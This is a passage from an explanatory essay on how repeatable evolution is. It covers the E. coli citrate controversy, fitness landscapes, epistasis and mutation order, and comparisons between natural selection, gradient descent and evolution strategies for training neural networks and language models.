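Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, restate the objection and add a calculation. They put the chance of activating *citT* at about 1 in 10⁵ and the chance of the necessary *dctA* mutation at about 1 in 10⁹. The chance of both is then

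10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹⁴

They estimate that the LTEE had produced about 10¹⁴ cells by the time the trait evolved, so they see no need for a special history to explain it. They argue that if Lenski had chosen the K-12 strain, all twelve populations would probably have evolved the ability rapidly.

Leon and colleagues reply that direct selection removes the obstacles that made history matter. When citrate is the only food left for days or weeks, even a weak citrate user has an enormous advantage over cells that cannot grow. A slow start on fresh glucose then makes little difference, and mutations that improve growth on glucose offer little competition. In the LTEE, the bacteria spend only about 16 to 18 hours a day without growing. The quick evolution of citrate use under direct selection therefore does not show that the first step would have succeeded under daily feeding.

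Lenski's group has not changed its view. Its later paper, *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, describes the ability to grow on citrate as historically contingent and links it to the population's earlier adaptation to acetate.

The critics make a convincing case that *E. coli* can easily evolve the ability in other conditions. But the feeding schedule and the *dcuS* defect cannot by themselves explain the replays. All the clones descended from the same defective founder and faced the same conditions within each experiment, yet the later clones produced more citrate users. Minnich and Hovde's calculation doesn't account for this difference either, because it gives every cell the same chance whatever mutations it has inherited. It also multiplies the two probabilities as if both changes had to occur together. If a lineage can survive with the first change,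 it has many chances to acquire the second, so the odds of getting both depend heavily on whether the first change is helpful or harmful.

The reply from Leon and colleagues also does not explain why later clones still did better in two of the three sets of replays, which used plates where citrate was the only food. Strong selection for citrate use did not remove the effect of history there. The founder produced no citrate users on those plates, but it did in the weekly flasks. This may be because a mutant on a plate has to grow into a visible colony on citrate alone, whereas a weak citrate user in a flask can also grow on the other food and increase its share over several weeks.

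### Contingent in which sense?

Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "contingency." *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* points out that the word can refer either to an unlikely event or to one that depends on an earlier event, a distinction close to Beatty's.

Minnich and Hovde associate contingency with rare earlier mutations that evolution would not repeat. They deny that citrate use is contingent because *E. coli* can evolve it repeatedly and quickly. Lenski's group calls the trait contingent because earlier mutations changed its chances of evolving in the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE). A trait can be contingent in this sense and still evolve easily from another starting point or with another feeding schedule.

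Despite their different conclusions, both sides accept that the bacteria reused an existing transporter, that *citT* and *dctA* are the central genes, and that only one of the twelve populations evolved the ability. Neither disputes that the result depended on the founding strain and on how often the researchers supplied fresh medium. The critics' explanation also includes a contingency, because the *dcuS* defect arose in an ancestor of REL606 before the LTEE began, and by their account the twelve populations would have evolved very differently without it.

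They also disagree about whether Ara−3 needed the mutations it acquired during the LTEE to evolve citrate use under daily feeding. The replays and the removal of the *gltA* mutation suggest that some of these mutations made a large difference. The prediction about K-12 remains untested, because Van Hofwegen and colleagues gave their cultures at least a week between transfers. Growing twelve flasks of K-12 on the LTEE's daily schedule would test it, and growing twelve more of REL606 with *dcuS* repaired would show how much of any difference was due to the defect.

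## Why some outcomes repeat: fitness landscapes, mutation order and population size

In the population that evolved citrate use, the same genetic change slightly helped the founder, harmed many later strains and then became helpful again. Biologists explain such reversals with a fitness landscape, a map from each genotype to its reproductive success in a given environment. The shape of this map and the supply of mutations largely determine how often replicate populations evolve in similar ways.

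### Peaks and interacting mutations

The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape in 1932. It is a map of genotypes in which neighbours differ by one mutation and height represents fitness. Natural selection moves a population uphill, because fitter mutants spread and less fit ones die out. A genotype that is fitter than all its neighbours is a peak, and selection alone cannot move a population off it. *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023) quotes Wright's worry that "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", even if there are much higher ones elsewhere.

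On the smoothest landscapes, a given mutation adds the same amount of fitness whatever the rest of the genotype. There is only one peak, and a population can acquire the beneficial mutations in any order. Five mutations allow 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, so two populations may well take different routes, but they will end at the same genotype.

Real landscapes are less simple because of epistasis, in which a mutation's effect depends on which others are present. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reviews how epistasis changes the routes open to a population. If epistasis changes only the size of a mutation's benefit, every order remains open. Under sign epistasis, a mutation that helps in one genotype does harm in another, and selection blocks any order in which it would arise where it does harm. The first step towards citrate use is an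 example. In reciprocal sign epistasis, each of two mutations reverses the effect of the other. If every mutation affects fitness, a landscape needs at least one such pair to have more than one peak, though a pair does not guarantee a second peak.

### What the picture of hills leaves out

A fitness landscape drawn as hills has only two horizontal directions, but a gene 1,000 letters long has 3,000 neighbours (sequences that differ from it by one letter). A genotype that looks like a peak when an experimenter varies a few letters may therefore have a fitter neighbour that differs elsewhere in the gene.

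A random landscape shows how much the extra directions can matter. If every genotype's fitness were an independent draw, a genotype with n neighbours would be a peak whenever it had the highest of n + 1 draws. The probability of that is

1 / (n + 1)

With 4 neighbours, 20 per cent of genotypes would be peaks, but with 3,000 only about 0.03 per cent would be. There would still be an enormous number of peaks, because there are so many possible genes, but nearly every genotype would have at least one fitter neighbour.

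A population can take any uphill step on a fitness landscape, not just the steepest, so one genotype can lead to many peaks. Srivastava and colleagues report that on random landscapes of long DNA sequences, the average peak can be reached by uphill paths from about 53 per cent of all genotypes. Because the sets of genotypes that lead to different peaks overlap so much, a population's starting point may have little effect on which peak it reaches, and the order in which mutations arise can matter more.

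The number of peaks is a poor guide to how easily populations can climb. In one standard model, isolated pairs of conflicting mutations block nearly all long uphill routes, even though the landscape is fairly smooth. In another, a slight overall slope towards one genotype makes that genotype reachable from far away, however rugged the landscape. Populations may be unable to reach a peak in practice even when there is only one. A computer scientist constructed a single-peaked landscape with just 120 variable positions. A population taking one step a second would need longer than the age of the universe to reach the top, though nobody knows whether any real landscape is like this.

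### The chance of a shared first step

Suppose that beneficial mutations are so rare that each one spreads through the whole population or disappears before the next arises. Roy (2009), in *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*, puts a new mutation's chance of spreading at roughly 2s, where s is its fitness advantage. A mutation with an advantage of 5 per cent therefore succeeds about one time in ten. If several beneficial mutations arise equally often, the chance that mutation i is the first to spread is its share of the total advantage:

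pᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Two replicate populations both begin with mutation i with probability pᵢ², so the chance that they take the same first step, whichever it is, is

P(match) = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

For example, three mutations with advantages of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 have shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The match probability is 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.375. Three equally good mutations would give 0.333 and ten would give 0.1. First steps therefore repeat often only when there are few options or one is much better than the rest.

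However, some mutations arise more often than others. If one of the mutations with an advantage of 0.05 occurs four times as often as each of the other two, the shares become 0.29, 0.57 and 0.14, and the match probability rises to 0.43. The most common first step is now one of the less beneficial mutations. An outcome can therefore repeat because the mutation that produces it arises often, even if another mutation would be more beneficial.

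Experimenters can directly change which kinds of mutation are common. Deepa Agashe and colleagues did this by altering the DNA-copying machinery of *E. coli*, as described in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026). Strains that mostly produced normally rare kinds of mutation had a wider choice of beneficial mutations, while strains that produced even more of the usual kinds had up to ten times fewer.

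A trait is also easier to find if many genotypes produce it. Srivastava and colleagues describe RNA simulations in which populations settled on a common shape although they could have reached a fitter but rarer one. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* reports that simulated populations found the highest peak more often when more genotypes encoded it.

### Competition in large populations

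In a large population, the next beneficial mutation usually arises before the last one has finished spreading, so the lineages carrying the two mutations compete, as they did in the LTEE. In a population of 100 million cells, a mutation with a 5 per cent advantage needs about 380 generations to grow from one cell to half the population. One with a 10 per cent advantage needs only about 190, so it can arise more than 100 generations later and still overtake the first.

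Competition therefore favours the biggest gain more strongly than the rare-mutation formula does. Suppose that the best of the three mutations in the example now wins in 90 per cent of populations and the others win in 5 per cent each. The match probability rises from 0.375 to

0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.815

In the extreme case, which biologists call a greedy walk, the fittest neighbour always wins and every replicate takes the same first step.

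A larger population makes the same mutation win more often only if one mutation is clearly the best. If 300 different DNA letter changes disable the same gene with the same benefit, a larger population will not make any one of them more likely to win. It may still make separate populations more likely to change the same gene. Very large populations can also produce two mutations in one cell before either has spread, which lets them follow routes that evolution cannot take one mutation at a time.

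Another reason evolution is less repeatable in small populations is that selection has little influence over which mutations spread, so replicate populations diverge. By Roy's figures, a mutation with no effect is 1/(2Ns) times as likely to spread as one with advantage s, where N is the effective population size. If s is 0.05, the mutation with no effect is 1/100 as likely to spread in a population of 1,000, but equally likely in a population of 10.

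### Two mutations, two peaks

The smallest landscape on which populations can end at different peaks has two genes, each with an original form (a or b) and a mutant form (A or B).

| Genotype | Fitness | Fitter neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 1.00 | Ab and aB |
| Ab | 1.10 | none |
| aB | 1.05 | none |
| AB | 1.02 | Ab and aB |

Each mutation helps on its own, but adding the second lowers fitness, which is called reciprocal sign epistasis. If mutations are rare and equally frequent, a population that starts at ab goes to Ab with probability 0.10/0.15, or two thirds, and to aB with probability one third. Two replicate populations therefore reach the same genotype with probability 4/9 + 1/9, or about 0.56. If the populations were large enough for mutations to compete, nearly all of them would go to Ab.

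The third of populations that reach aB stay there, although Ab is fitter. To move to the Ab peak, a lineage has to gain A and lose B, and the genotypes in between are 3 to 5 per cent less fit than aB. Lineages this much less fit usually die out within a few dozen generations. A typical mutation rate for a single letter of *E. coli* DNA is about one change in five billion copies. If each of the two changes occurs at that rate, a rough calculation suggests that a population of 100 million cells would stay at aB for tens of billions of generations.

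Wright thought that drift might carry small populations across such valleys. Without drift or a change in the environment, one early accident has a lasting effect. Replays from ab would produce Ab two thirds of the time, while replays from aB would almost never do so.

### Five mutations and 120 orders

Biologists can now measure fitness landscapes. In an early example, *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins* (2006), Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues studied five mutations in a bacterial gene for an enzyme that breaks down penicillin and related drugs. Together, the mutations raise resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime about 100,000-fold. The researchers built all 32 combinations and measured the resistance of each. Of the 120 possible orders of acquiring the five mutations, only 18 increased resistance at every step.

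Sign epistasis blocked the other 102 mutational paths. For example, a mutation called G238S makes the enzyme better at breaking down cefotaxime but also less stable and more likely to clump together. Another mutation, M182T, makes the enzyme more stable. It brought no benefit on its own, but in a gene that already had G238S it raised the resistance threshold from 1.4 to 32 micrograms of cefotaxime per millilitre.

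This landscape has only one peak, so selection would eventually lead every population to the same combination of the five mutations. Weinreich and colleagues calculated that half of all populations would also acquire the mutations in one of just four orders if every beneficial step were equally likely, or one of just two if larger gains were more likely to spread. They suggested that a replay of protein evolution "might be surprisingly repetitive".

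Roy summed the squared probabilities of whole routes and found that two populations would take the same route 7.8 per cent of the time if all beneficial steps were equally likely, and 20.9 per cent of the time if steps with larger gains were more likely. If all 120 orders were possible and equally likely, two populations would take the same route 0.8 per cent of the time.

Roy also allowed steps that leave resistance unchanged, which raised the number of usable orders from 18 to 78. Repeatability fell only from 7.8 to 7.4 per cent when such steps were 1 per cent as likely as beneficial ones. It fell to 1.9 per cent when they were equally likely, as they would be in a very small population. The number of usable orders can therefore be misleading, because evolution may rarely follow most of them.

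The main limitation is that the researchers chose five mutations already known to work well together. Evolution in a hospital could involve other mutations and might end on a different peak. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* examined four positions in another protein and allowed many more changes at each. These extra options allowed detours, in which a population gains a mutation and later loses or replaces it. Within smaller sets of mutations, though, a few routes again accounted for most of the probability.

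### Rugged but climbable

Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, mapped a much larger landscape by varying nine letters of an *E. coli* gene that can provide resistance to the antibiotic trimethoprim. They measured the fitness of 99.7 per cent of the 4⁹ = 262,144 possible genotypes in the presence of the drug. Most were about as unfit as genotypes with no working copy of the enzyme that the gene encodes. After setting aside those with no working neighbours, the researchers analysed a connected landscape of 135,178 genotypes.

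The landscape had 514 peaks, and 408 of them were lower in fitness than the ordinary form of the gene. In simulations of a million populations from random starting points, 76.5 per cent reached one of the 74 high peaks, even though Wright's worry suggests that most would get stuck. In more realistic simulations with competing lineages, 73.1 per cent reached one.

Which high peak a run reached was much harder to predict. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations from each of 1,000 genotypes. Runs from the same genotype typically ended on about 31 different high peaks, with an average of 36 per cent ending on the most common one. Two peaks chosen at random differed at an average of 6.7 of the nine letters, so the peaks were not close variants of each other.

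How repeatable this is depends on the level of description. Most populations became highly resistant, and all the high peaks have one of two chemically similar amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) at the same key position. But the full sequence varied widely. These differences could make two populations with similar fitness fare very differently if a doctor switched to a chemically modified version of trimethoprim, because only some of the mutations found on high peaks also protect against it.

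Populations reach high peaks less often on some other landscapes. Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, repeated the simulations on six measured landscapes, including this one. The chance of reaching the highest 14 per cent of peaks ranged from 32.4 to 96.9 per cent. On completely random landscapes it was about 25 per cent, still more than the 14 per cent expected if populations were equally likely to reach every peak.

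Li and Zhang also question how rugged the trimethoprim landscape is. Papkou and colleagues had estimated that a maximally rugged landscape would have about as many peaks as the real one. Li and Zhang tested this by shuffling the measured fitness values among the genotypes and counting the peaks. The real landscape had only 9 per cent as many peaks as the shuffled ones, or 35 per cent if they shuffled only the genotypes with a working enzyme. This suggests that populations can climb the landscape easily partly because it is smoother than it first appeared.

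The landscapes of DNA that controls genes can also be rugged. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor* mapped 17,765 variants of a site where a protein attaches to switch genes off, and found 2,092 peaks, of which only 58 worked better than the natural site. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* found that peaks were about as far apart as randomly chosen genotypes, which Papkou and colleagues had also found.

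Li, Majic and Westmann conclude from such maps that ruggedness may make evolution less predictable without trapping it. They also warn that each map applies to one strain in one laboratory environment. A different drug dose or temperature can move the peaks, and a genotype that thrives in a flask may fail in nature.

### How predictability fades as proteins diverge

These maps cover a few positions in one version of a gene. Over long periods, the rest of the gene also changes, and through epistasis those changes can alter the effects of the mutations on the map. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2022), in *Epistatic drift causes gradual decay of predictability in protein evolution*, followed this process in part of a protein that binds to DNA and helps animals respond to steroid hormones. They used the sequences of living species to reconstruct seven ancestral versions, spanning 700 million years,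 and added two present-day ones. They then tested every possible amino-acid change at all 76 positions of each version, using yeast cells that glowed more brightly when the protein worked better.

Sixty per cent of the mutations had significantly different effects in different versions, and 22 per cent helped in some and harmed in others. Most of these effects changed gradually, through many weak interactions, with no overall trend towards better or worse. A mutation could therefore be harmless for millions of years, become harmful, and later become harmless again.

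Park and colleagues measured how quickly a mutation's past effect stops predicting its present one. They modelled the correlation between its effects in two versions as an exponential decay, which has the form

r = 2^(−d/h)

Here d is how much the two sequences have diverged and h is the mutation's memory half-life. With a half-life of 25 per cent divergence, the correlation falls to 0.5 after 25 per cent divergence and to 0.25 after 50 per cent. The half-lives ranged from 3 per cent to practically unlimited. For about a quarter of mutations, the effect in the ancestor of all steroid receptors was almost useless for predicting the effect in a human receptor. More than half kept their original effects throughout. Many of those probably destroy every version of the protein, so they are better evidence of which changes will not evolve than of which will.

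In *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021) tested whether such changes lead evolution to different solutions. They worked with a family of proteins that help control cell death. Some members bind two partner proteins, BID and NOXA, while others bind only BID. The researchers inserted the genes for six versions, four of them reconstructed ancestors, into viruses that could multiply only if the protein bound the right partner. Three versions had to lose the ability to bind NOXA and three had to gain it. Four replicate populations of each version evolved for four days, or about 100 rounds of viral replication.

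All 24 populations evolved the required binding. Across them, 100 amino-acid changes became reasonably common, but 73 of these appeared in only one population, and only four arose repeatedly from more than one starting protein. This count combines two opposite tasks, which somewhat exaggerates the differences, but distantly related proteins had almost no changes in common even when they had the same task. As in the maltose experiment with LTEE clones, the replicates let the researchers separate the effects of chance and history. History mattered more as the starting proteins became more distantly related, and it eventually outweighed chance.

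Mutations that don't affect fitness when they occur can still influence later evolution. Li, Majic and Westmann describe an experiment in which *E. coli* populations accumulated mutations in a gene for a yellow fluorescent protein while the protein continued to work normally. When selection then favoured green fluorescence, these populations adapted faster and reached higher fitness than populations without the earlier mutations. They also adapted in a wider variety of ways, while the other populations tended to acquire the same few mutations.

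### Parallel and contingent at once

*Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* describes an experiment in which evolution was more repeatable where mutations depended heavily on earlier ones, contrary to what one might expect. In July 2015, researchers put five populations of *E. coli* in fresh medium and never fed them again. The survivors have lived on the remains of dead cells ever since. The researchers sequenced 637 clones over the first six years.

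Among cells with normal mutation rates, about 88.5 per cent of mutations fell in genes or other DNA regions that had mutated in at least two populations, though these regions make up less than 6 per cent of the genome. More than 90 per cent of clones had a mutation in one of two genes for RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. The exact mutation was often the same, which is rare in the LTEE. The researchers suggest that intense competition for scarce food and a small number of useful first steps together explain the similarity.

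They then looked for mutations that tended to occur together in the 18 separate lineages within these populations. Of 268 regions that mutated repeatedly, 91 tended to mutate together with at least one other. In most of the 351 most reliable pairs, one mutation consistently came first. For example, mutations in the genes *atoC* and *atoS* appeared only in cells that already had a mutation in *fadR*. The researchers knew from earlier work that these mutations together let the bacteria feed on butyrate, a waste product that *E. coli* makes but normally cannot eat.

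Populations can evolve in close parallel even when a later mutation depends strongly on an earlier one, if the earlier one is very likely. Suppose 95 per cent of populations acquire mutation A, and 95 per cent of those then acquire B, which is useless without A. About 90 per cent will have both. If only half of populations acquired A, fewer than half would have B, even though B would depend on A just as much.

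The evidence for dependence is mostly statistical. Mutations with large benefits tend to spread early, so two mutations might regularly appear in the same order without affecting each other. The researchers reply that this would not explain why some mutations appear only alongside one particular early mutation. Their method also detects only combinations that occur at least twice, so it would have missed a unique event like the evolution of citrate use.

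In another experiment, the same laboratory changed only the volume of the cultures. Smaller cultures accumulated beneficial mutations more slowly and evolved less similarly to one another. This fits the idea that evolution is more repeatable in larger populations, although the researchers attribute the result to weaker selection in small cultures and did not test competition between mutations separately. Many of the genes that mutated repeatedly also differed between volumes, so the agreement among the five original populations depended partly on their culture volume.

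## How far natural selection and gradient descent are the same process

A fitness landscape turned upside down looks like a loss surface, the map from each setting of a network's weights to its error. Selection moves a population up the fitness landscape, while gradient descent moves a network down the loss surface. Selection filters random mutations after they occur, whereas gradient descent calculates a direction before each step. But Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that when mutations are small enough, filtering them moves a network, on average, in the direction gradient descent would calculate.

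### How filtered mutations follow the gradient

The procedure in the proof uses a single copy of a network. At each step, it adds a small random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the loss does not rise, the procedure keeps the change. If the loss rises by ΔU, it keeps the change with probability

e^(−βΔU)

and otherwise restores the old weights. Physicists call this the Metropolis rule and use it to simulate particles at a given temperature. The number β sets how strict selection is. At β = 0 every mutation survives, and as β grows towards infinity no harmful mutation does.

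The argument is easiest to follow for one weight. Suppose that the loss slopes upwards to the right, with slope g. A small mutation ε changes the loss by about gε. The procedure keeps every mutation to the left, because these lower the loss, but rejects a fraction of about βgε of those to the right. If it kept them all, moves to the left and right would cancel out, so the average movement comes entirely from the rejected moves. The average of ε × βgε over the whole bell curve is βgσ², and the right-hand side accounts for half of it. Therefore

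average change per step = −(βσ²/2) × g

This is the gradient descent update with a learning rate of βσ²/2. The same calculation works for every weight in a larger network, whatever its design. Each weight also receives random noise with a variance of about σ² per step.

For example, if σ is 0.01, β is 10 and the slope is 1, the average step is 0.0005, one twentieth of the typical random step. The noise partly cancels out over time. On a constant slope, the downhill movement and the typical noise are both 0.2 after 400 steps, but after 10,000 steps the downhill movement is 5 and the typical noise is 1.

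If the procedure rejects every harmful mutation, the average step still points straight downhill, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is. This corresponds to clipped gradient descent, a variant that limits the length of each step.

Whitelam and colleagues tested the proof by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. Under the strict rule, they evolved a network with 7,489 weights many times from the same starting point. The average of these runs nearly matched, weight by weight, the network that gradient descent produced. In a smaller network with β set to 1,000, single runs did not much resemble gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs matched it.

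### What living populations do differently

The proof assumes that the loss is nearly linear across each step, that the same weights always have the same loss, and that a mutation's survival depends only on how it changes the loss. Living populations violate all three. The duplication that let *E. coli* feed on citrate changed the activity of a whole gene at once. The bacteria also fed on acetate that other cells released, so a mutation's value depended on the surrounding cells. And a helpful mutation can disappear because a rival lineage has a better one.

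The exact acceptance rule may matter less than the other two assumptions. The Metropolis rule accepts every improvement, while in a large population with rare mutations, a mutation with advantage s spreads with a probability of only about 2s. On a straight slope, s is proportional to the size of the mutation. If fitness rises with slope g and mutation sizes have variance σ², the average change per mutation is gσ², which is again proportional to the slope. Selection can therefore approximate gradient ascent even though it loses most helpful mutations.

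*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) starts from a population genetics model that assumes strong selection and rare mutations. The algorithm tries N random changes of limited size and adopts the best. The paper proves that, on a smooth surface, the chosen change approaches the step that stochastic gradient descent would take on the same batch of data as N grows without limit and the steps shrink.

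Real networks are far from this limit. About 7 per cent of random directions lie within 30 degrees of the gradient in three dimensions, but only about one in 10³¹ does in 100 dimensions. Even so, when Kucharavy and colleagues tried 20 changes per step, a network with 9,854 weights recognised handwritten digits with more than 60 per cent accuracy after 800 steps.

Evolving a network may work without closely following one direction because many different directions are good enough. Gradient steps calculated from different batches of four images were most often about 80 degrees apart, so stochastic gradient descent does not closely follow one direction either. Mutations that improved the network were about as far apart in direction as random pairs of mutations. Two evolving copies of the network could therefore both improve from the first step while moving in almost unrelated directions.

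### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, makes a more general case for treating natural selection and gradient descent as one kind of process. Arthur says a system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the states just before it. A population under natural selection meets these conditions, and so can a single object that changes over time.

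Arthur's main illustration is a lock with 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters. Someone trying one random combination per second would need about 10²⁵ years to find a given phrase. If each correct letter stayed in place, the search would take about ten minutes even if the letters had to be found in order, and it would involve no population or reproduction.

In training, random batches of data supply the variation. A network with a high loss usually has a steep gradient and changes quickly, while one near an optimum changes slowly and so lasts longer. A small learning rate keeps the network similar from one step to the next.

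Arthur considers the objection that gradient steps are not blind variation, because the gradient biases them towards improvement. Arthur replies that selective breeding is also biased, yet still meets the usual conditions for evolution by selection. This comparison is weak, since breeders choose which animals reproduce but not which mutations occur. The proof by Whitelam and colleagues answers the objection better, because it shows that blind mutation followed by selection can produce the same average movement as steps biased from the beginning.

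Still, classing both processes as cumulative selection does little to show whether their results repeat. The lock has one solution, so every successful search ends with the same phrase. A process on a landscape with hundreds of peaks can also meet Arthur's conditions, but its runs may end far from one another.

### The same average movement, a different spread

Two methods can move in the same direction on average and still differ in how often they reach each outcome. On the earlier loss, (w² − 1)², which has its lowest points at 1 and −1, gradient descent with small steps from w = 0.1 always leads to 1. From the same start, the Metropolis rule with β = 10 and very small mutations reaches 1 first in about 73 per cent of runs and −1 first in the other 27 per cent. Smaller mutations would not change these odds, because they reduce the downhill movement and the variance of the noise in the same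 proportion.

Even the average is misleading here. If each run stops when it first reaches a lowest point, the average weight is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. The loss at that weight is about 0.62, and no run ended there. The averages match for a single small step from a shared position, but over a whole run they match only if the runs stay close together or the slope changes at a constant rate. The strict rule would avoid the problem in this example, because a run that starts at 0.1 would have to increase its loss to cross the hill at zero.

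If a weight has no effect on the loss for any example, its gradient is always zero, so gradient descent never changes it. Random mutations do change it, and selection doesn't remove them because they don't affect the loss, so the weight drifts like a neutral variant in a population. Evolved networks may therefore differ more from one another than gradient-trained ones, even when they perform equally well.

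### One chemical classifier, trained both ways

In *Evolutionary chemical learning in dimerization networks*, Tkachenko, Mognetti and Maslov (2025) directly compared the spread of outcomes. They simulated a mixture of molecules that bind in pairs, where the strength of each bond acts like a weight in a neural network. They trained the mixture to distinguish three chemical cocktails whose ingredient amounts varied randomly. In the evolutionary version, each round produced variants with random changes to the bonds, and the best variant became the parent of the next round.

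The researchers trained the mixture 20 times with each method on the same three cocktails. Evolution and gradient descent performed almost equally well, though gradient descent did slightly better across a wider set of tests. No two runs produced the same wiring, but the gradient-trained networks resembled each other more than the evolved ones did.

| What the researchers compared | Gradient descent | Evolution |
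|---|---|---|
| Strong bonds that recurred across runs | Five, in most runs | Two |
| Concentration of the hidden molecules | Always the maximum allowed | Varied widely, never the maximum |

Hidden molecules are neither inputs nor outputs. Tkachenko and colleagues conclude that evolution behaves as if it had a "higher effective temperature". In the Metropolis rule, a higher temperature means a lower β, which gives noise more influence over where a run ends.

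One would expect this pattern if evolution were a noisier version of gradient descent. However, the wiring comparison used only one set of cocktails. The two methods also weakened unnecessary bonds in different ways, and their settings don't correspond exactly, so the settings may explain part of the difference.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

A better-known comparison found a much larger difference between evolved and gradient-trained networks. It used Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked as parents. A small network drew each picture by computing each point's colour from its position. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took a network that had evolved to draw a skull and rearranged it into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then gave the same structure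 random weights and trained it by gradient descent to copy the skull.

The two pictures are virtually identical, but the networks produce them in different ways. Each network's only input is a position, so the response of every internal unit can be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, most units show irregular patches, and the two sides match only in the final output.

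Changing a single weight in the evolved network can alter the height of the mouth and leave a recognisable skull, whereas changing one in the trained network distorts the picture in ways that make no visual sense. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal structure a "fractured entangled representation", because it handles one regularity in several separate pieces and mixes features that should be independent. They think similar structure might make it harder for large models to generalise and learn new things.

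The difference may depend more on the route to the picture than on whether mutation or gradient descent changed the network. Picbreeder had no fixed target. Its networks started small and gained units over many generations, and its visitors probably favoured regular pictures. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a skull, so later changes could build on that symmetry. Kumar and colleagues also cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm but made Picbreeder pictures its explicit targets. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals, which suggests that they were fractured too.

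Later experiments support this reading. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network, replaced its weights with random ones and trained it with a gradient method. Many of the internal units became symmetrical, although the network was still less organised than the original. In further tests, they measured the proportion of weights they could change, one at a time, without making the picture unrecognisable. This proportion peaked at a number of layers that differed from picture to picture. Some of the evolved skull's advantage may therefore come from its wiring.

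Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the objective instead. While one network learned to draw a Picbreeder butterfly, a second network compressed and reconstructed the activity of the first network's internal units. The first network was penalized for activity that the second could not reconstruct well. It still drew the butterfly accurately, but its units became visibly more regular, which shows that gradient descent does not have to produce fractured structure. In a separate test on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, the best version of this penalty cut the training steps needed to solve unseen problems by a factor of about 12.

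### Evolving language models

The skull networks are tiny, but researchers can now adjust every weight in a language model through random mutations, using a method called evolution strategies. They add random noise to many copies of the model, score each copy, and move the original towards the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly. Every copy contributes to the update, so the method is closer to estimating the gradient than to survival of the fittest. It also starts from a model already trained by gradient descent.

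Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, needed only 30 copies per step. They tested seven models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Evolution strategies beat two standard reinforcement learning methods on all seven. They raised one three-billion-weight model's accuracy from 10.0 to 60.5 per cent, while the best reinforcement learning method reached 32.5 per cent. The researchers also found that evolution strategies gave more consistent results from run to run, which seems to contradict the idea that evolution produces a wider spread of outcomes.

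Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a model with about four billion weights on four tasks, using either evolution strategies or GRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question. When they trained a fresh copy on each task, 100 steps of evolution strategies gave higher accuracy than GRPO on three of the four. When they trained one model on all four tasks in turn, evolution strategies had moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO had after the first task, and in a nearly perpendicular direction. GRPO left about 88 per cent of the weights practically unchanged, while evolution strategies changed almost all of them.

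Random drift explains nearly all of this extra movement. Hoy and colleagues show that in directions with no effect on the task, the squared distance should grow as

α²dT / N

where α is the learning rate, d the number of weights, T the number of steps and N the number of copies. With α = 0.00075, four billion weights, 100 steps and 30 copies, the predicted distance is √7,500, or about 87. The measured distance was 87.28. After all four tasks, or 400 steps, the formula gives 173, and the researchers measured 173.00.

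However, when Hoy and colleagues blended the two methods' final models in different proportions, accuracy on the trained tasks never collapsed. Both solutions therefore seem to lie in one broad region of good performance, where many weights can vary with little effect on those tasks.

Those weights may still matter for other tasks. On a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent under evolution strategies but rose to 78.3 per cent under GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also links the loss of earlier abilities to larger and more widespread weight changes. Evolution strategies did not damage every ability, though. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, instruction following improved by 2.2 percentage points under evolution strategies and fell by 1.3 under GRPO.

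Side effects may also vary more between runs with evolution strategies than with GRPO. Hoy and colleagues measured how much training on one task changed the model's answers on the other three, relative to the change on the task itself. Over three seeds, this ratio averaged 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.41 for evolution strategies, and 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.11 for GRPO. Three seeds are too few to estimate either spread well, but the result suggests how Qiu and colleagues could find consistent behaviour on the tasks they tested even if runs differed on others.

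## Where the analogy with gradient descent fails

Whitelam and colleagues proved that small random mutations can follow the gradient on average, but a training run still differs from an evolving population. Some differences should make training more repeatable than evolution, and others less.

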